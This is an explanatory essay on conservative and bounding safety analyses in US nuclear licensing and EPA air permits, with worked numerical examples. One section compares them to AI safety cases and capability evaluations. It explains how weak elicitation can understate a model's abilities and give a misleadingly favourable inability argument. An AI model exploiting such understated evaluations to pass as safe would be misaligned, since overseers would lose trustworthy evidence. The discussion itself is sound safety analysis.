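# When a conservative, simplified evaluation is good enough for a regulator, and whether AI safety evaluations can meet that test

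## What a conservative evaluation is and what a regulator is asked to accept

A conservative evaluation is a safety analysis that deliberately replaces some detail with pessimistic assumptions, so that the result looks worse than the truth probably is. A regulator who finds even that result acceptable can approve the request without the missing detail, since the detail could only have improved the result. Nuclear safety has the most explicit rules for using pessimistic assumptions in place of detail. Developers of advanced AI systems now face a related demand to show, with tests that are also incomplete, that a system is safe enough to release.

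A fire in a nuclear power plant room that holds pumps, cables and electrical cabinets could burn out in a waste bin or destroy everything in the room. To estimate how often each happens, an analyst needs a fire model that includes the position of every combustible item, the spread of heat and smoke, and the response time of the sprinklers. The analyst can avoid that work by assuming that any fire destroys everything in the room and that the sprinklers never help. If the risk still comes out tolerable, the analyst asks the regulator to accept that result without a fire model. *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017), written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, gives a very similar example.

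The room adds f × d × c to the yearly risk of core damage, where f is the yearly number of fires in the room, d is the chance that a fire destroys the room's equipment, and c is the chance that the rest of the plant then fails to protect the reactor core. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fire starts once in 1,000 years and that c is 1 in 20,000. If d is set to 1, meaning that every fire destroys the equipment, the room contributes one core damage accident in 20 million years. A fire model might lower d to 0.1 and cut that risk to a tenth, but it cannot raise d above 1. If one accident in 20 million years is already low enough, the model cannot change the decision. The sufficiency test is to check whether anything omitted or simplified could change the decision at hand.

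Regulators also have reasons to accept a conservative evaluation. In its glossary of risk terms, the NRC notes that a request which passes under pessimistic assumptions may not need a realistic assessment, which can require detailed and time-consuming modelling. The data for a realistic model may not exist, for example when a reactor has not been built and nobody can inspect its rooms. A reviewer can also check one simple assumption faster than several hundred detailed ones.

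In exchange, the regulator has to be sure that the assumed worst case is the worst, that the analyst has not understated how often it happens, and that the analysis fits the decision. Setting d to 1 fixes only one of the three numbers. If fires start far more often than the analyst assumed, or if a fire can spread through an open door to the backup pumps in the next room, the true figure could exceed the pessimistic estimate.

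### Degrees of pessimism

A best-estimate analysis aims for the most accurate value and states its uncertainty. It uses the most realistic inputs available, without deliberate caution or optimism. A conservative analysis gives a worse result than a best estimate would, so that its error lies on the safe side. A bounding analysis is the strictest kind of conservative analysis and combines the worst credible outcome with the highest credible likelihood. Here, an outcome is "credible" if relevant experts can believe in it and it has a sound technical basis.

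Suppose an operator has ten minutes to open a valve. A best estimate might give a 1 in 100 chance that the operator fails, and a conservative analysis 1 in 10. A bounding analysis assumes a failure probability of 1.

Drouin and colleagues allow an analysis to count as conservative when only its estimate of likelihood or only its estimate of consequences is pessimistic, but they want the other estimate to be realistic, because an optimistic one would cancel part of the caution. In the fire room, an analyst could set d to 1 and then take an optimistic f from an unusually tidy plant. The product might not be conservative, although it would still be labeled that way.

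A bounding value's percentile in the best-estimate distribution measures how conservative it is. If the value sits at the 95th or 98th percentile, the analyst gives the true value only a 5 or 2 percent chance of being higher. Drouin and colleagues leave percentiles out of the definition because, to show that a value sits at a given percentile, the analyst would first have to do the best-estimate analysis that the bounding analysis was meant to avoid. So the person who submits a bounding analysis can usually say which way it errs, but not by how much.

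The result must then stay below an acceptance limit for the decision to be favourable. The distance between the result and the limit is the margin. When a plant's owner proposes a change, the NRC looks at the rise in core damage frequency (CDF), the expected number of core damage accidents per reactor per year, and treats one in a million as a marker for a "small" rise. If the limit were set at that value, a conservative result of 0.2 in a million would leave a margin of a factor of five. A result of 0.9 in a million would also pass, but only just, and Drouin and colleagues ask for a more convincing argument about whatever the analysis leaves out as the total approaches the limit. The pessimism built into the result gives additional protection, but its size is unknown and it does not count towards the margin.

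Analysts also use conservative results for screening, which means dropping a contributor from detailed study once they have shown it is too small to matter. Some screening needs no numbers. For example, analysts can rule out avalanches at a plant in the middle of a desert. For a fire compartment, one criterion that Drouin and colleagues list is a mean CDF below one in 10 million per year and a frequency of large early releases of radioactive material below one in 100 million per year. The invented room above, at one in 20 million, would meet the first limit but would still have to meet the second. All the screened compartments together should also stay below 5 percent of the plant's total CDF from internal fires, because many small omissions can add up to a large one.

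If the bounding analysis fails, the analyst can try again with less pessimistic assumptions, and eventually with a full best-estimate model. The failure is weak evidence of danger, because it may show only that the assumptions were too crude to settle the matter.

### Probabilistic risk assessment and the 1995 policy

The fire room is one small part of a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), a model that lists accident sequences and estimates the frequency and consequences of each. Each sequence begins with an initiating event, such as a broken pipe, and branches wherever a safety system or an operator can succeed or fail. In the NRC's example of a parachute jump, the jumper leaves the aircraft, the main chute fails, the reserve chute fails, and the sequence ends in a casualty. Adding up the frequencies of all sequences that end in core damage gives the core damage frequency (CDF). Core damage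 means fuel damage severe enough that the radioactive material it frees could seriously affect public health if it escaped, though the containment building would often hold it in. The NRC's answers to common questions about PRA include CDF estimates for 61 American reactors, most of them from 2008 or later. The estimates range from about 4 in a million to 1 in 10,000 per year of reactor operation, with a median near 1 in 20,000.

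American regulators at first mostly followed a deterministic approach. They chose a set of accidents and required every plant to have systems that could cope with them. The first comprehensive probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) of nuclear plants, published in 1975, exposed a weakness in that approach by showing that a small pipe break could contribute more to the total risk than the large break plants had to be designed to withstand. Both major investigations of the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island recommended wider use of PRA.

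The general policy came with the NRC's *Use of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Methods in Nuclear Regulatory Activities* (1995), a statement in which the commissioners committed the agency to four things:

- more use of PRA in all regulatory matters, as far as methods and data allow, as a complement to the deterministic rules;
- use of PRA to remove unnecessary conservatism from existing requirements and, where appropriate, to support new ones;
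- PRA evaluations "as realistic as practicable", with the supporting data open to public review;
- attention to uncertainty when the agency uses its safety goals to judge whether plants in general need new requirements.

The commissioners acknowledged that, in the older rules, regulators had dealt with gaps in their knowledge by imposing requirements they hoped were conservative, and that PRA had since exposed some of those gaps. One public commenter suspected a bias towards deregulation, and another feared an additional layer of regulation.

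The third commitment, that PRAs should be realistic, seems to conflict with accepting an analyst's claim that every fire in the room destroys everything. In 1991 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel that advises the NRC, argued that caution belongs in the decision. If the analysis is already conservative and a conservative decision follows, it wrote, "self-deception can result, or resources can be squandered". The NRC quotes this with approval but then describes a less strict practice. Analysts begin with conservative assumptions everywhere, see which scenarios look important, and refine those, leaving crude assumptions where they make no difference. This is reasonable, but which assumptions can stay crude depends on the question the analyst had in mind, and the NRC warns that the same model needs care when it is used to answer a different one.

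How much of a PRA an applicant can leave out is again under discussion. In March 2026 the NRC finalised new licensing rules for advanced reactors, known as Part 53 (Nuclear News, *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule*, 2026). The central requirement, reproduced in the American Nuclear Society's slides *A Perspective on Systematic Risk Evaluations* (2026), is that a plant must have a PRA, "other systematic risk evaluations", or a combination of the two. In August 2026 the NRC released its *Draft Interim Staff Guidance* (2026) for comment, which is meant to help its staff review both kinds of evaluation.

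### The same request for an AI system

An AI developer who wants to release a new model is in a position rather like the plant owner's. The developer cannot test everything users might do with the model, and wants someone to accept that the tests are enough.

AI safety evaluations use different terms, most of which can be illustrated with one invented example. A threat model is an explicit account of who could use an AI model to cause which harm, and by what steps. For example, a criminal group without skilled programmers might use the model to break into a hospital's network and lock its records for ransom. A capability evaluation is a test of what the model can do when directed to do it. Evaluators might have it attack a replica of the hospital's network and count how often it gets in. Elicitation is the prompting, tools, extra training and computing that evaluators use to draw out the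 model's full ability, such as giving it a password-cracking program and a hundred attempts instead of one.

The results feed into a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For example, a developer might argue that a model is safe enough to offer to the public through a website with monitoring in place. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes how other industries use safety cases and how AI developers might. The developer writes the case, an internal or external reviewer examines it, and a board or a regulator decides. The system is presumed unsafe until the argument shows otherwise. The paper also reports the standing criticism from other industries that safety cases can give a false sense of assurance, because a good one is very hard to write and to review.

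The simplest safety case rests on the argument that the system is safe enough because it cannot do the harmful thing even if it tries (an inability argument). In the hospital example, the developer would argue that the model poses no unacceptable risk of this kind because it never got past the first firewall, even with every tool the evaluators could give it. Buhl and colleagues sketch a fuller version, in which a risk is unacceptable if the system has a yearly probability of one in 10 million or more of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. Experts translate this limit into "red lines", capabilities that the system must not have, and evaluators test whether it crosses any of them. The sketch also includes a buffer for a year of expected gains after release from better prompting and scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps), and for a substantial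 amount of further training. Once the model's gains exceed the buffer, the developer has to write a new case. Buhl and colleagues offer this as an illustration and do not claim that such a case would be sound, even for near-term systems.

On paper this looks much like the fire room, with a limit, a simplified analysis and an allowance for what the analyst does not know, but it differs in what the analyst knows about the direction of the error. The fire analyst didn't need the true value of d, only which end of the scale was worse and that the scale stops at 1. Reactor analysts sometimes misjudge the direction, as the small pipe breaks showed, but they can usually identify the assumption that makes the answer worse and use it.

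An AI evaluator often cannot make a test conservative by simplifying it. The evaluator doesn't know how much more the model could do under better elicitation, and shortcuts such as a plain prompt, a missing tool, or ten attempts where an attacker would make a thousand tend to lower the score. A low score supports the argument that the model is safe because it is unable to cause harm. Crude capability evaluations therefore favour the developer by understating the model's ability, whereas a crude analysis of the fire room counts against the plant that submits it by overstating the risk.

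The evaluator could copy the fire analyst and assume that the model succeeds at every step of the hospital attack. That would be a bounding analysis of the model's ability, but it would give up the inability argument, and the developer would have to rely on safeguards to make its case. To keep the argument, the evaluator has to estimate the gap between the ability measured in testing and the most that anyone could get from the model. The buffer that Buhl and colleagues propose is one attempt to do this for the period after release. Its size is based on a forecast of future gains, and if that forecast is too low, the evaluation errs on the unsafe side.

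## Testing whether a simplified analysis is enough for the decision

Reactor owners in the United States can follow a written procedure to check whether a gap in their probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) could change a decision. Drouin and colleagues divide it into seven stages, A to G. In Stage A, the licensee (the company that holds the plant's operating licence) checks that the procedure suits its request. In Stage B it compares the request with its existing PRA, and in Stage C it deals with whatever that PRA leaves out. Stage D covers uncertain input values, and Stage E covers uncertain models. In Stage F the licensee prepares its submission, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reviews in Stage G. Most of the sufficiency test takes place in Stages B and C, and NRC staff check it again during their review.

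### Stating the decision and finding the gap

The licensee has to state the decision first, because the risk measure and the acceptance limit depend on it. For changes to an operating plant, the NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), the third revision of Regulatory Guide 1.174, sets the limits for CDF and the large early release frequency (LERF). LERF is the expected number of accidents per year in which a large amount of radioactive material escapes before evacuation and other emergency measures take effect. A frequency of 10⁻⁶ is one in a million per reactor per year, and 10⁻⁷ is one in 10 million.

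A rise in core damage frequency (CDF) of less than 10⁻⁶ counts as very small, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) will normally consider the request even if the licensee has not calculated the plant's total CDF. For a rise between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵, the licensee must show that the total is below 10⁻⁴. The NRC would not normally consider a larger rise. The limits for large early release frequency are ten times lower.

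These limits affect how much analysis the licensee needs. If a change raises CDF by 5 × 10⁻⁷, a model of the affected equipment may be enough, but at 5 × 10⁻⁶ the licensee needs a CDF figure for the whole plant. The NRC describes the limits as approximate and keeps some discretion near them. A licensee with permission to approve its own changes has no such discretion and must bring any result above the limit to the NRC.

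Next the licensee traces what the change would affect. Suppose it wants to replace a component qualified to survive earthquakes with one that isn't. If the new component is just as reliable in every other situation, only the earthquake part of the PRA matters, and the plant doesn't need a good fire model for this decision. If the new component also breaks down more often in ordinary use, the fire model may matter too. What counts as a "complete" PRA therefore depends on the change, and the licensee has to work it out for each request.

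A PRA can omit a hazard, an operating state or some detail. Drouin and colleagues list more than 40 hazards for analysts to consider, from earthquakes and aircraft crashes to mussels that clog a cooling-water intake. Some PRAs cover a plant only while it runs at power, not while it is shut down. Missing detail is harder to spot. For example, PRAs usually leave pipes out of their models of safety systems. If a licensee wants to rank its pipes by importance for inspection, it can add pipe failures to the model or use the pumps and valves on each stretch of pipe as proxies for the pipe.

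This comparison can find only the gaps that somebody has thought of. The NRC's *Web-based Course on NUREG-1855* (2017), which teaches the procedure, illustrates the danger with the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where concentrated boric acid had badly corroded the head of the reactor vessel. In some such cases, engineers had underestimated how fast the steel would corrode because they made wrong assumptions about the leaks. A bounding analysis cannot cover a mechanism the analyst has not listed. Partly for this reason, the NRC also expects safety margins, several layers of protection and monitoring after approval, however low the calculated risk.

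### Upgrade, narrow or bound

A licensee that finds a gap can upgrade the PRA, narrow the request or bound the missing part. Upgrading means modelling the missing part, which can be a large job if that part is a whole hazard or operating state.

A licensee can narrow the request so that the gap no longer matters. If the PRA does not cover shutdown, the licensee can promise not to change any component that would help in a shutdown accident. The unknown shutdown risk is then the same before and after the change, so it does not affect the difference in risk. It is still part of the plant's total CDF, so this works best for requests small enough not to need the total.

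Bounding means showing, with a deliberately pessimistic estimate, that the missing part is too small to affect the decision. If the estimate suggests that a hazard could affect the decision, and the NRC has endorsed a technical standard for modelling that hazard, the licensee has to build a model that meets the standard or narrow the request. It can submit a conservative estimate of a significant contributor only where no such standard exists. Drouin and colleagues think a conservative analysis is mainly useful for showing that something is small. They consider it a poor guide to what matters most in a plant, because exaggerated contributors can mask the important ones.

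The rules for new advanced reactors may allow more simplification. According to ANS slides, the NRC's explanation of Part 53 lets applicants use bounding or simplified methods for any hazard or operating state if they supply an acceptable technical basis. In the extreme case, the designer of a small reactor might analyze a single worst accident instead of the whole list of accidents.

The detail of a PRA should match how the licensee uses it. Under Regulatory Guide 1.174, the more a request relies on PRA results, the more the NRC asks of the PRA. It asks for less if the change lowers the risk or barely raises it, or if the case rests mostly on traditional engineering. The NRC's *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Risk-Informed Activities* (2020), the third revision of Regulatory Guide 1.200, covers the quality of the plant's basic PRA and follows the same principle.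 In that guide, the NRC refers readers back to the procedure by Drouin and colleagues for bounding analyses. In every case the licensee has to justify the level of detail, and the NRC does not have to prove that it is too low.

### From bounding to realistic analysis

Before calculating anything, an analyst checks whether a contributor can be dropped on qualitative grounds, for example because the hazard cannot reach the plant or because another part of the PRA already includes it.

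The NRC's documents conflict on whether a licensee can drop a hazard merely because its plant meets the Standard Review Plan, the handbook that NRC staff use to review reactor designs. Drouin and colleagues do not accept that compliance alone makes a hazard negligible, because a calculation might still give a CDF above the screening value. Regulatory Guide 1.200, however, lists compliance with the 1975 edition of the plan, or any later one, among the recognised reasons to drop a hazard. The guide is more recent, but a licensee that relied on compliance alone would still have no figure for the risk from the hazard it dropped.

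If no qualitative argument works, the analyst moves to a quantitative analysis, usually starting with the crudest kind, a bounding analysis. For a rupture of the reactor vessel, the analyst can assume that the hole is below the core, so the emergency pumps can never cover the fuel with water again. The analyst then doesn't have to model ruptures that would leave some water in place.

A bounding analysis sometimes needs only a worst outcome, without a highest frequency. If even the largest credible explosion at a nearby depot could not damage the plant, the analyst can drop the explosion from the analysis, whatever its frequency. If it could, the analyst also has to put an upper limit on its frequency.

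When the bounding result is too high, the analyst can try a conservative analysis that doesn't assume the worst case. For earthquakes, the analyst might assume that every earthquake cuts the plant off from the electricity grid. A more pessimistic version assumes that every earthquake also breaks a small pipe. Both overstate the effect of weak tremors, which usually do neither, but the version without the pipe break gives a lower result and may be enough for the decision.

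Drouin and colleagues call the least conservative option a realistic but limited analysis. The analyst uses realistic figures, but only for as much of the problem as necessary. If the initiating event is rare enough, the analyst drops it. Otherwise, the analyst splits it into accident sequences and drops those that are rare enough. The analyst may end up building a full best-estimate model of whatever remains, and may still find that the contributor is too large to drop.

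Each of these steps gives the reviewer more to check, because it replaces an obviously pessimistic assumption with a figure that needs evidence, so it is sensible to stop at the crudest analysis that passes. If a contributor never passes the screening test, the licensee can keep its conservative estimate in the total. The decision is the same if the total still meets the acceptance limit.

### When a conservative analysis is acceptable

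There is little detailed guidance on how to carry out a bounding or conservative analysis, and the right method depends on the event and the request. Drouin and colleagues therefore set three general conditions:

- **Coverage.** The analyst has considered every relevant way in which the missing item could affect the plant, so that a worse credible outcome is unlikely to have escaped notice.
- **Frequency.** The frequency is at least as high as the highest credible total for everything that the analysis covers.
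- **Fitness.** The analysis suits the request at hand.

They illustrate the conditions with a PRA that leaves out loss-of-coolant accidents, in which a broken pipe drains cooling water from the reactor. If the analyst fills the gap by studying only breaks between 8 and 24 inches wide (about 20 to 60 centimetres), the result does not bound the missing accidents, because a break outside that range could be worse. Wider breaks are an obvious worry, but narrower ones can also be dangerous. Water escapes more slowly through a narrow break, so the pressure in the reactor stays high and some of the emergency pumps cannot push water in against it. An analyst who assumed that bigger breaks are always worse would therefore get the direction of the error wrong.

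The frequency condition keeps the analyst from underestimating how often the omitted accidents happen. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the PRA omits small breaks with a frequency of 3 × 10⁻⁴ a year, medium breaks with 4 × 10⁻⁵ and large breaks with 5 × 10⁻⁶, and that large breaks have the worst outcome. An analyst who uses the large break to represent all three has to use their combined frequency, 3.45 × 10⁻⁴. Using the frequency of large breaks alone would make the result 69 times lower and leave out nearly all the accidents the analysis was meant to cover. If the combined figure is too pessimistic to be useful, the analyst can bound each group separately and add up the results.

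An analysis can be sound and still not be enough for a new decision. For example, a plant may have screened tornado debris out of its PRA because concrete barriers block it. If a new request involves moving a barrier for a few weeks during maintenance, that reason no longer holds. The licensee therefore has to check, for each new request, whether the change would undermine any earlier screening decisions.

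The NRC's staff check the same points in Stage G. For a bounding analysis, they ask whether the licensee has found the worst credible outcome and whether its likelihood is high enough. For a conservative one, they look for overlooked effects that could be more severe. For a realistic one, they ask whether the data and models are as realistic as the screening criterion requires. If the justification is missing or too weak, they will probably reject the submission as a risk-informed application, which means the licensee cannot use its risk figures to support the change.

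### A worked example with thirty rooms

The rooms in this example are invented, but the screening values they have to meet are the ones Drouin and colleagues give for fire compartments, a CDF below 10⁻⁷ and a LERF below 10⁻⁸. A small room holds some safety equipment and little that can burn. Fires start there at a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ a year, or once in 50,000 years.

| Assumption | Calculation | CDF per year | Below 10⁻⁷? |
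|---|---|---|---|
| Every fire leads to core damage | 2 × 10⁻⁵ × 1 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | No |
| One fire in 100 leads to core damage | 2 × 10⁻⁵ × 0.01 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | No |
| As above, and the sprinklers fail to stop one fire in 10 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ × 0.01 × 0.1 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | Yes |

The bounding result is 200 times the limit. Using a conservative damage probability of 0.01 lowers it to twice the limit. The analyst then takes credit for the sprinklers, which lowers it to a fifth of the limit, so it passes. This last calculation combines a conservative figure for damage with a more realistic one for the sprinklers, which Drouin and colleagues allow. It is valid only if 0.01 is the probability of core damage from a fire that is not put out. If that figure already included the effect of the sprinklers, the analyst would have counted them twice and made the result ten times too low.

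The room still has to meet the criterion for large early releases. If the analyst assumes that every core damage accident leads to such a release, the LERF is also 2 × 10⁻⁸, which is twice the screening value. So the analyst needs evidence that the containment building would prevent a large early release in more than half of these accidents. With a conservative release probability of 0.1, the LERF falls to 2 × 10⁻⁹ and the room passes.

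Suppose the plant has thirty such rooms, which together contribute 30 × 2 × 10⁻⁸ = 6 × 10⁻⁷ a year. If the plant's total CDF from internal fires is 10⁻⁵, the 5 percent cap on all screened rooms together is 5 × 10⁻⁷. The thirty rooms exceed this cap even though each passes on its own. Drouin and colleagues give the cumulative limit precedence for accident sequences, because an analyst could otherwise split one large contributor into pieces that are each small enough to drop. For instance, a hall with a CDF of 3 × 10⁻⁷ would fail the limit for a single compartment, but would pass if the analyst divided it into ten.

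The analyst can fix this by dropping 24 of the rooms, which contribute 4.8 × 10⁻⁷, and studying the other six in detail. Better evidence about the sprinklers would also help. If it showed that they fail to stop 8 fires in 100 instead of 10, the estimate for all thirty rooms would fall to 4.8 × 10⁻⁷ and the analyst could drop them all. The true risk may be far lower than either estimate, but the cap applies to the estimate, so unnecessary pessimism about many small contributors can create extra work.

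Under Regulatory Guide 1.200, the NRC expects analysts who drop a room from detailed analysis on numerical grounds to keep its estimated risk in the plant's total. They also have to reconsider every such room when they study fires that spread between rooms. A fire that starts in a harmless storeroom and reaches the pumps next door can therefore still appear in the results.

### Screening values for other contributors

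For initiating events, the screening value depends on how much protection is left after the event. Drouin and colleagues allow an analyst to drop an event if its frequency is below both 10⁻⁶ a year and 10 percent of the plant's core damage frequency from internal events, and if core damage would also require at least two independent sets of safety equipment to fail. Below 10⁻⁷ a year and 1 percent, the equipment requirement no longer applies, but the event must not damage the core directly or open a path around the containment building. Below 10⁻⁸ a year, the analyst can drop the event without further conditions.

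One accepted test for dropping a hazard such as flooding is a core damage frequency (CDF) below 10⁻⁶ a year in a demonstrably conservative analysis. Under another, the analyst can drop the hazard if the most severe flood that the plant's designers allowed for comes less than once in 100,000 years and would lead to core damage less than one time in ten. Multiplying these two limits gives the same 10⁻⁶ a year. The analyst must also check smaller floods, because a flood that comes once in 100 years and does modest damage can contribute more to the risk than an enormous but extremely rare one.

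A fixed screening value can also be too high for a very safe plant. If a new reactor has a total CDF of 5 × 10⁻⁷, a hazard that adds 9 × 10⁻⁷ would pass the ordinary test even though it would nearly triple the total. The NRC therefore wants the screening value lowered for designs with much lower risk.

The combined probability of several human errors needs its own minimum value. Suppose an accident requires three operators to make separate mistakes, each with a probability of 1 in 100. Multiplying these gives 1 in a million, which is too low if the mistakes share a cause, such as a confusing alarm or a badly written procedure. Drouin and colleagues suggest using a combined probability of at least 10⁻⁵ unless a detailed study of the links between the errors supports a lower one.

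### How close the result is to the limit

Simple arithmetic explains why a licensee needs a more convincing argument about omissions when its result is near the acceptance limit. Let L be the limit, R the risk from everything in the model, and U an upper limit on the risk from everything outside it. The omission cannot change the decision if

R + U < L, or equivalently U < L − R.

If the limit is 10⁻⁶ and the modelled risk is 10⁻⁷, the licensee only has to show that the risk missing from the model is less than nine times the modelled risk. A rough argument may be enough for that. If the modelled risk is 9.5 × 10⁻⁷, the missing risk has to be below 5 × 10⁻⁸, one-nineteenth of the modelled risk, and a rough argument is rarely precise enough to show that.

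Both NRC documents apply this reasoning. In Regulatory Guide 1.174, the NRC says that a simple bounding analysis may suffice, without a detailed study of uncertainty, when the result is very small compared with the limit. It asks for more detail as the result gets closer. Drouin and colleagues turn the same idea into four regimes for the NRC's staff:

| Regime | Position of the mean result | What the licensee can expect |
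|---|---|---|
| 1 | About a tenth of the limit or less | A qualitative argument about uncertainty is generally enough, and the staff generally do not audit the PRA |
| 2 | Within about a factor of ten of the limit, but not approaching it | The staff look more closely at problems that outside reviewers found in the PRA, but an audit is unlikely |
| 3 | Slightly below or slightly above the limit | The staff expect extra precautions to offset the risk, and will probably audit the PRA |
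| 4 | Clearly above the limit | The staff typically refuse, unless the change lowers the plant's overall risk |

NRC staff classify a request by its mean result, the average over the uncertainty in the inputs. If the mean falls in Regime 2 and the 95th percentile in Regime 3, they treat the request as Regime 2. Meeting the limit therefore does not give 95 percent confidence that the true risk is below it. That would require comparing the 95th percentile with the limit, which is a stricter test than the NRC applies.

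If a licensee in Regime 4 believes that its result is high only because the analysis is conservative, the staff expect it to identify the conservative parts and replace them with a more realistic assessment. Regulatory Guide 1.174 is a little more flexible, and a licensee may argue that pessimistic assumptions have pushed its result into the wrong band. In that case, the NRC also wants to know about any harm that the numbers leave out, such as a heavier workload for the operators. Otherwise, a licensee could ask for credit for its conservative assumptions while ignoring risks left out of the analysis.

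### Air pollution permits

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has a simpler version of the same approach. A company that wants to build a large factory must show that the factory's emissions will not push pollution in the surrounding air above national limits. The rule for this calculation is the *Guideline on Air Quality Models* (Appendix W to Part 51 of Title 40 of the Code of Federal Regulations), last revised in November 2024 (EPA, 2024).

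The guideline recommends starting with a screening model, which makes simplified and conservative assumptions. The usual one for a factory chimney is AERSCREEN. It combines facts about the chimney and its emissions with a preset range of weather conditions, so the company does not need weather records for the site. It then calculates the highest concentration that any of those conditions would produce at ground level. If even this result shows that the factory clearly will not cause or contribute to a violation, the company may need no further modelling.

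If the screening model predicts a possible violation, the company can move to a refined model such as AERMOD, which uses hourly weather data and a more detailed account of how the smoke spreads. It can also accept pollution controls or limits on its operations that lower the screening result. These options closely resemble the nuclear licensee's options to upgrade its model or narrow its request. Some models have both screening and refined versions, such as CAL3QHC and CAL3QHCR, respectively, for road traffic.

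The EPA also has tiers of analysis for nitrogen dioxide. Chimneys emit mostly nitric oxide, part of which turns into nitrogen dioxide in the air. At the first tier, the company assumes that all of it does. This is a safe assumption, like assuming that a fire destroys everything in a room, because the fraction converted cannot exceed one. At the second tier, the company multiplies the result by a ratio based on air measurements, which by default lies between 0.5 and 0.9. At the third, it estimates the conversion from the amount of ozone in the local air and the make-up of the exhaust. Suppose the limit is 100 units, the air is otherwise clean, and a model predicts 120 units of nitrogen oxides. The factory would exceed the limit at the first tier, but at the second, a ratio of 0.75 gives 90 units and the factory passes.

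In both fields, a pass under pessimistic assumptions can settle the question, while a failure only means the applicant has to do more. Both depend on knowing which assumptions are pessimistic and on a regulator who can reject a method that does not suit the case. For example, AERSCREEN handles a single source, so a company with several chimneys may need to agree with the permitting authority on another approach.

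The main difference is who makes the analysis conservative. The EPA has built most of the caution into a standard model, so the company mainly has to enter the right facts about its factory. A nuclear licensee usually has to design its own bounding analysis and defend each pessimistic assumption. A custom analysis is harder to review, but it can handle unusual equipment and accidents that have no standard model.

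A national air quality standard is a fixed legal limit, and a permit authority cannot approve a factory that would cause a violation. By contrast, the NRC treats its risk limits as approximate and weighs the result together with safety margins and layers of protection, so a licensee can meet the limit and still fail to get approval.

Air pollution estimates are also easier to check, because scientists can compare a model's predictions with concentrations measured around real chimneys and find out whether the screening result really is too high. Nobody can do this for a change that adds 10⁻⁶ a year to a reactor's CDF. Even if 1,000 reactors made the change and ran for a century, we would expect only 0.1 extra core damage accidents. The NRC's reviewers therefore have to use the analysis itself, and data on its parts, such as how often fires start and how often sprinklers fail, to judge whether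 such an estimate is conservative.

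## A worked case: one worst accident in place of a full reactor risk assessment

In 2022 the staff of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) drafted a method that would have let the designers of some low-risk reactors study one worst accident instead of building a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). They called it the Alternative Evaluation for Risk Insights (AERI) and planned to include it in Part 53, the licensing rules for advanced reactors. The final rule has no separate AERI route, but the drafts are still a useful example of a conservative analysis because the staff described every step, from who may use the method to how a plant keeps the analysis current.

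The fullest account is the NRC's *Alternative Evaluation for Risk Insights (AERI) Methodology*, draft regulatory guide DG-1414. *Alternative Evaluation for Risk Insights (AERI) Framework* is an earlier, "pre-decisional" draft of the same guide. Both date from 2022, and neither represents a final NRC position.

AERI uses radiation doses and the risk of death among people near the plant instead of core damage frequency (CDF), which does not fit every advanced design. *Alternative Approaches Considered for Selected Topics*, a 2023 NRC staff paper for the commissioners, points out that the fuel in some designs is molten even in normal operation.

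### Which reactors could use the method

American regulators measure radiation doses in rem. For comparison, natural sources give an average American about 0.3 rem a year. To qualify for AERI under the 2022 draft, a designer had to show that the worst accident would expose a person 100 metres from the plant to no more than:

- 1 rem in the first four days after the release;
- a further 2 rem in the first year;
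- 0.5 rem in each later year.

Over fifty years this adds up to 1 + 2 + 49 × 0.5 = 27.5 rem. The designer could not assume that anyone would evacuate.

The reactor also had to meet these limits without active safety systems, such as pumps that need electricity. A passive safety feature counted only if it worked without equipment switching on or an operator acting, it would probably survive the accident, and no credible human error could disable it. For example, a designer could count the heat that escapes through the reactor's walls, but not a tank of emergency water behind a valve that has to open.

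The entry conditions do not depend on how often the accident happens, so a reactor with an extremely rare but severe worst accident would not qualify, however low its total risk. The staff wanted to limit the method to plants where, as they put it in the earlier draft, a PRA would bring only limited benefits for licensing decisions. The entry conditions therefore test whether a plant needs a PRA.

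A designer might not know early on whether a reactor would qualify for AERI. The staff warned that an applicant who chose AERI and later did not meet its entry conditions might then have to produce a PRA.

### Choosing the accident and estimating the dose

The applicant first lists possible accidents, using a companion guide. The list must cover all the radioactive material on the site, including material outside the reactor core, and any accident that involves several reactors at once. The applicant then picks the accident with the largest doses or the worst consequences for the public.

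The applicant may also combine the worst features of several accidents into one. The staff did not require the combined accident to be credible, so AERI permits an even more pessimistic case than an ordinary bounding analysis. One candidate the staff mention is a reactor that fails to shut down and can lose heat only by conduction and radiation. If the worst accident starts with an earthquake, the applicant should normally choose a large one, since larger earthquakes break more equipment. The applicant also has to know which parts fail at which earthquake size.

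A single accident is not always enough. Two accidents might be about equally frequent and harmful but release different substances at different times, so neither could stand in for the other. The applicant then has to analyze both, and both have to meet the entry conditions.

To estimate the dose at 100 metres, the applicant works out how much of each radioactive substance escapes and when. It can then enter these figures and weather data into MACCS, a computer program that models how a release spreads and affects people's health. The staff accepted comparable programs too.

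Except in the choice of accident, the staff preferred a realistic dose estimate and a realistic account of its uncertainty. They allowed some conservative assumptions if these did not distort the results. They explained in the earlier draft that excessive caution can make accidents of different severity look equally bad, or cause an applicant to overlook a design weakness.

If the dose is too high, the designer can change the reactor. The staff acknowledged that a design might have to give up some efficiency to qualify, for example by running at lower power.

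### Comparing the risk with the safety goals

The applicant then uses the same accident to produce a "demonstrably conservative" estimate of risk, meaning that the actual risk is very unlikely to be higher. This estimate covers people within ten miles (about 16 kilometres) of the plant, not someone 100 metres away, and accounts for the accident's frequency.

The applicant compares the result with two safety goals that the NRC adopted in 1986, one for early deaths from radiation and one for later deaths from cancer. Under the cancer goal, a plant should add no more than 0.1% to the existing cancer death risk of people nearby. The usual figure for this limit is two in a million (2 × 10⁻⁶) per person per year.

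Without a PRA, the applicant may have no good estimate of how often the worst accident happens. The staff therefore suggested assuming it happens once a year. In ordinary water-cooled reactors, events that could start an accident occur about once a year in total, although nearly all end harmlessly. The assumption treats every such event as if it led to the worst accident, so it meets the frequency condition that Drouin and colleagues set for bounding analyses.

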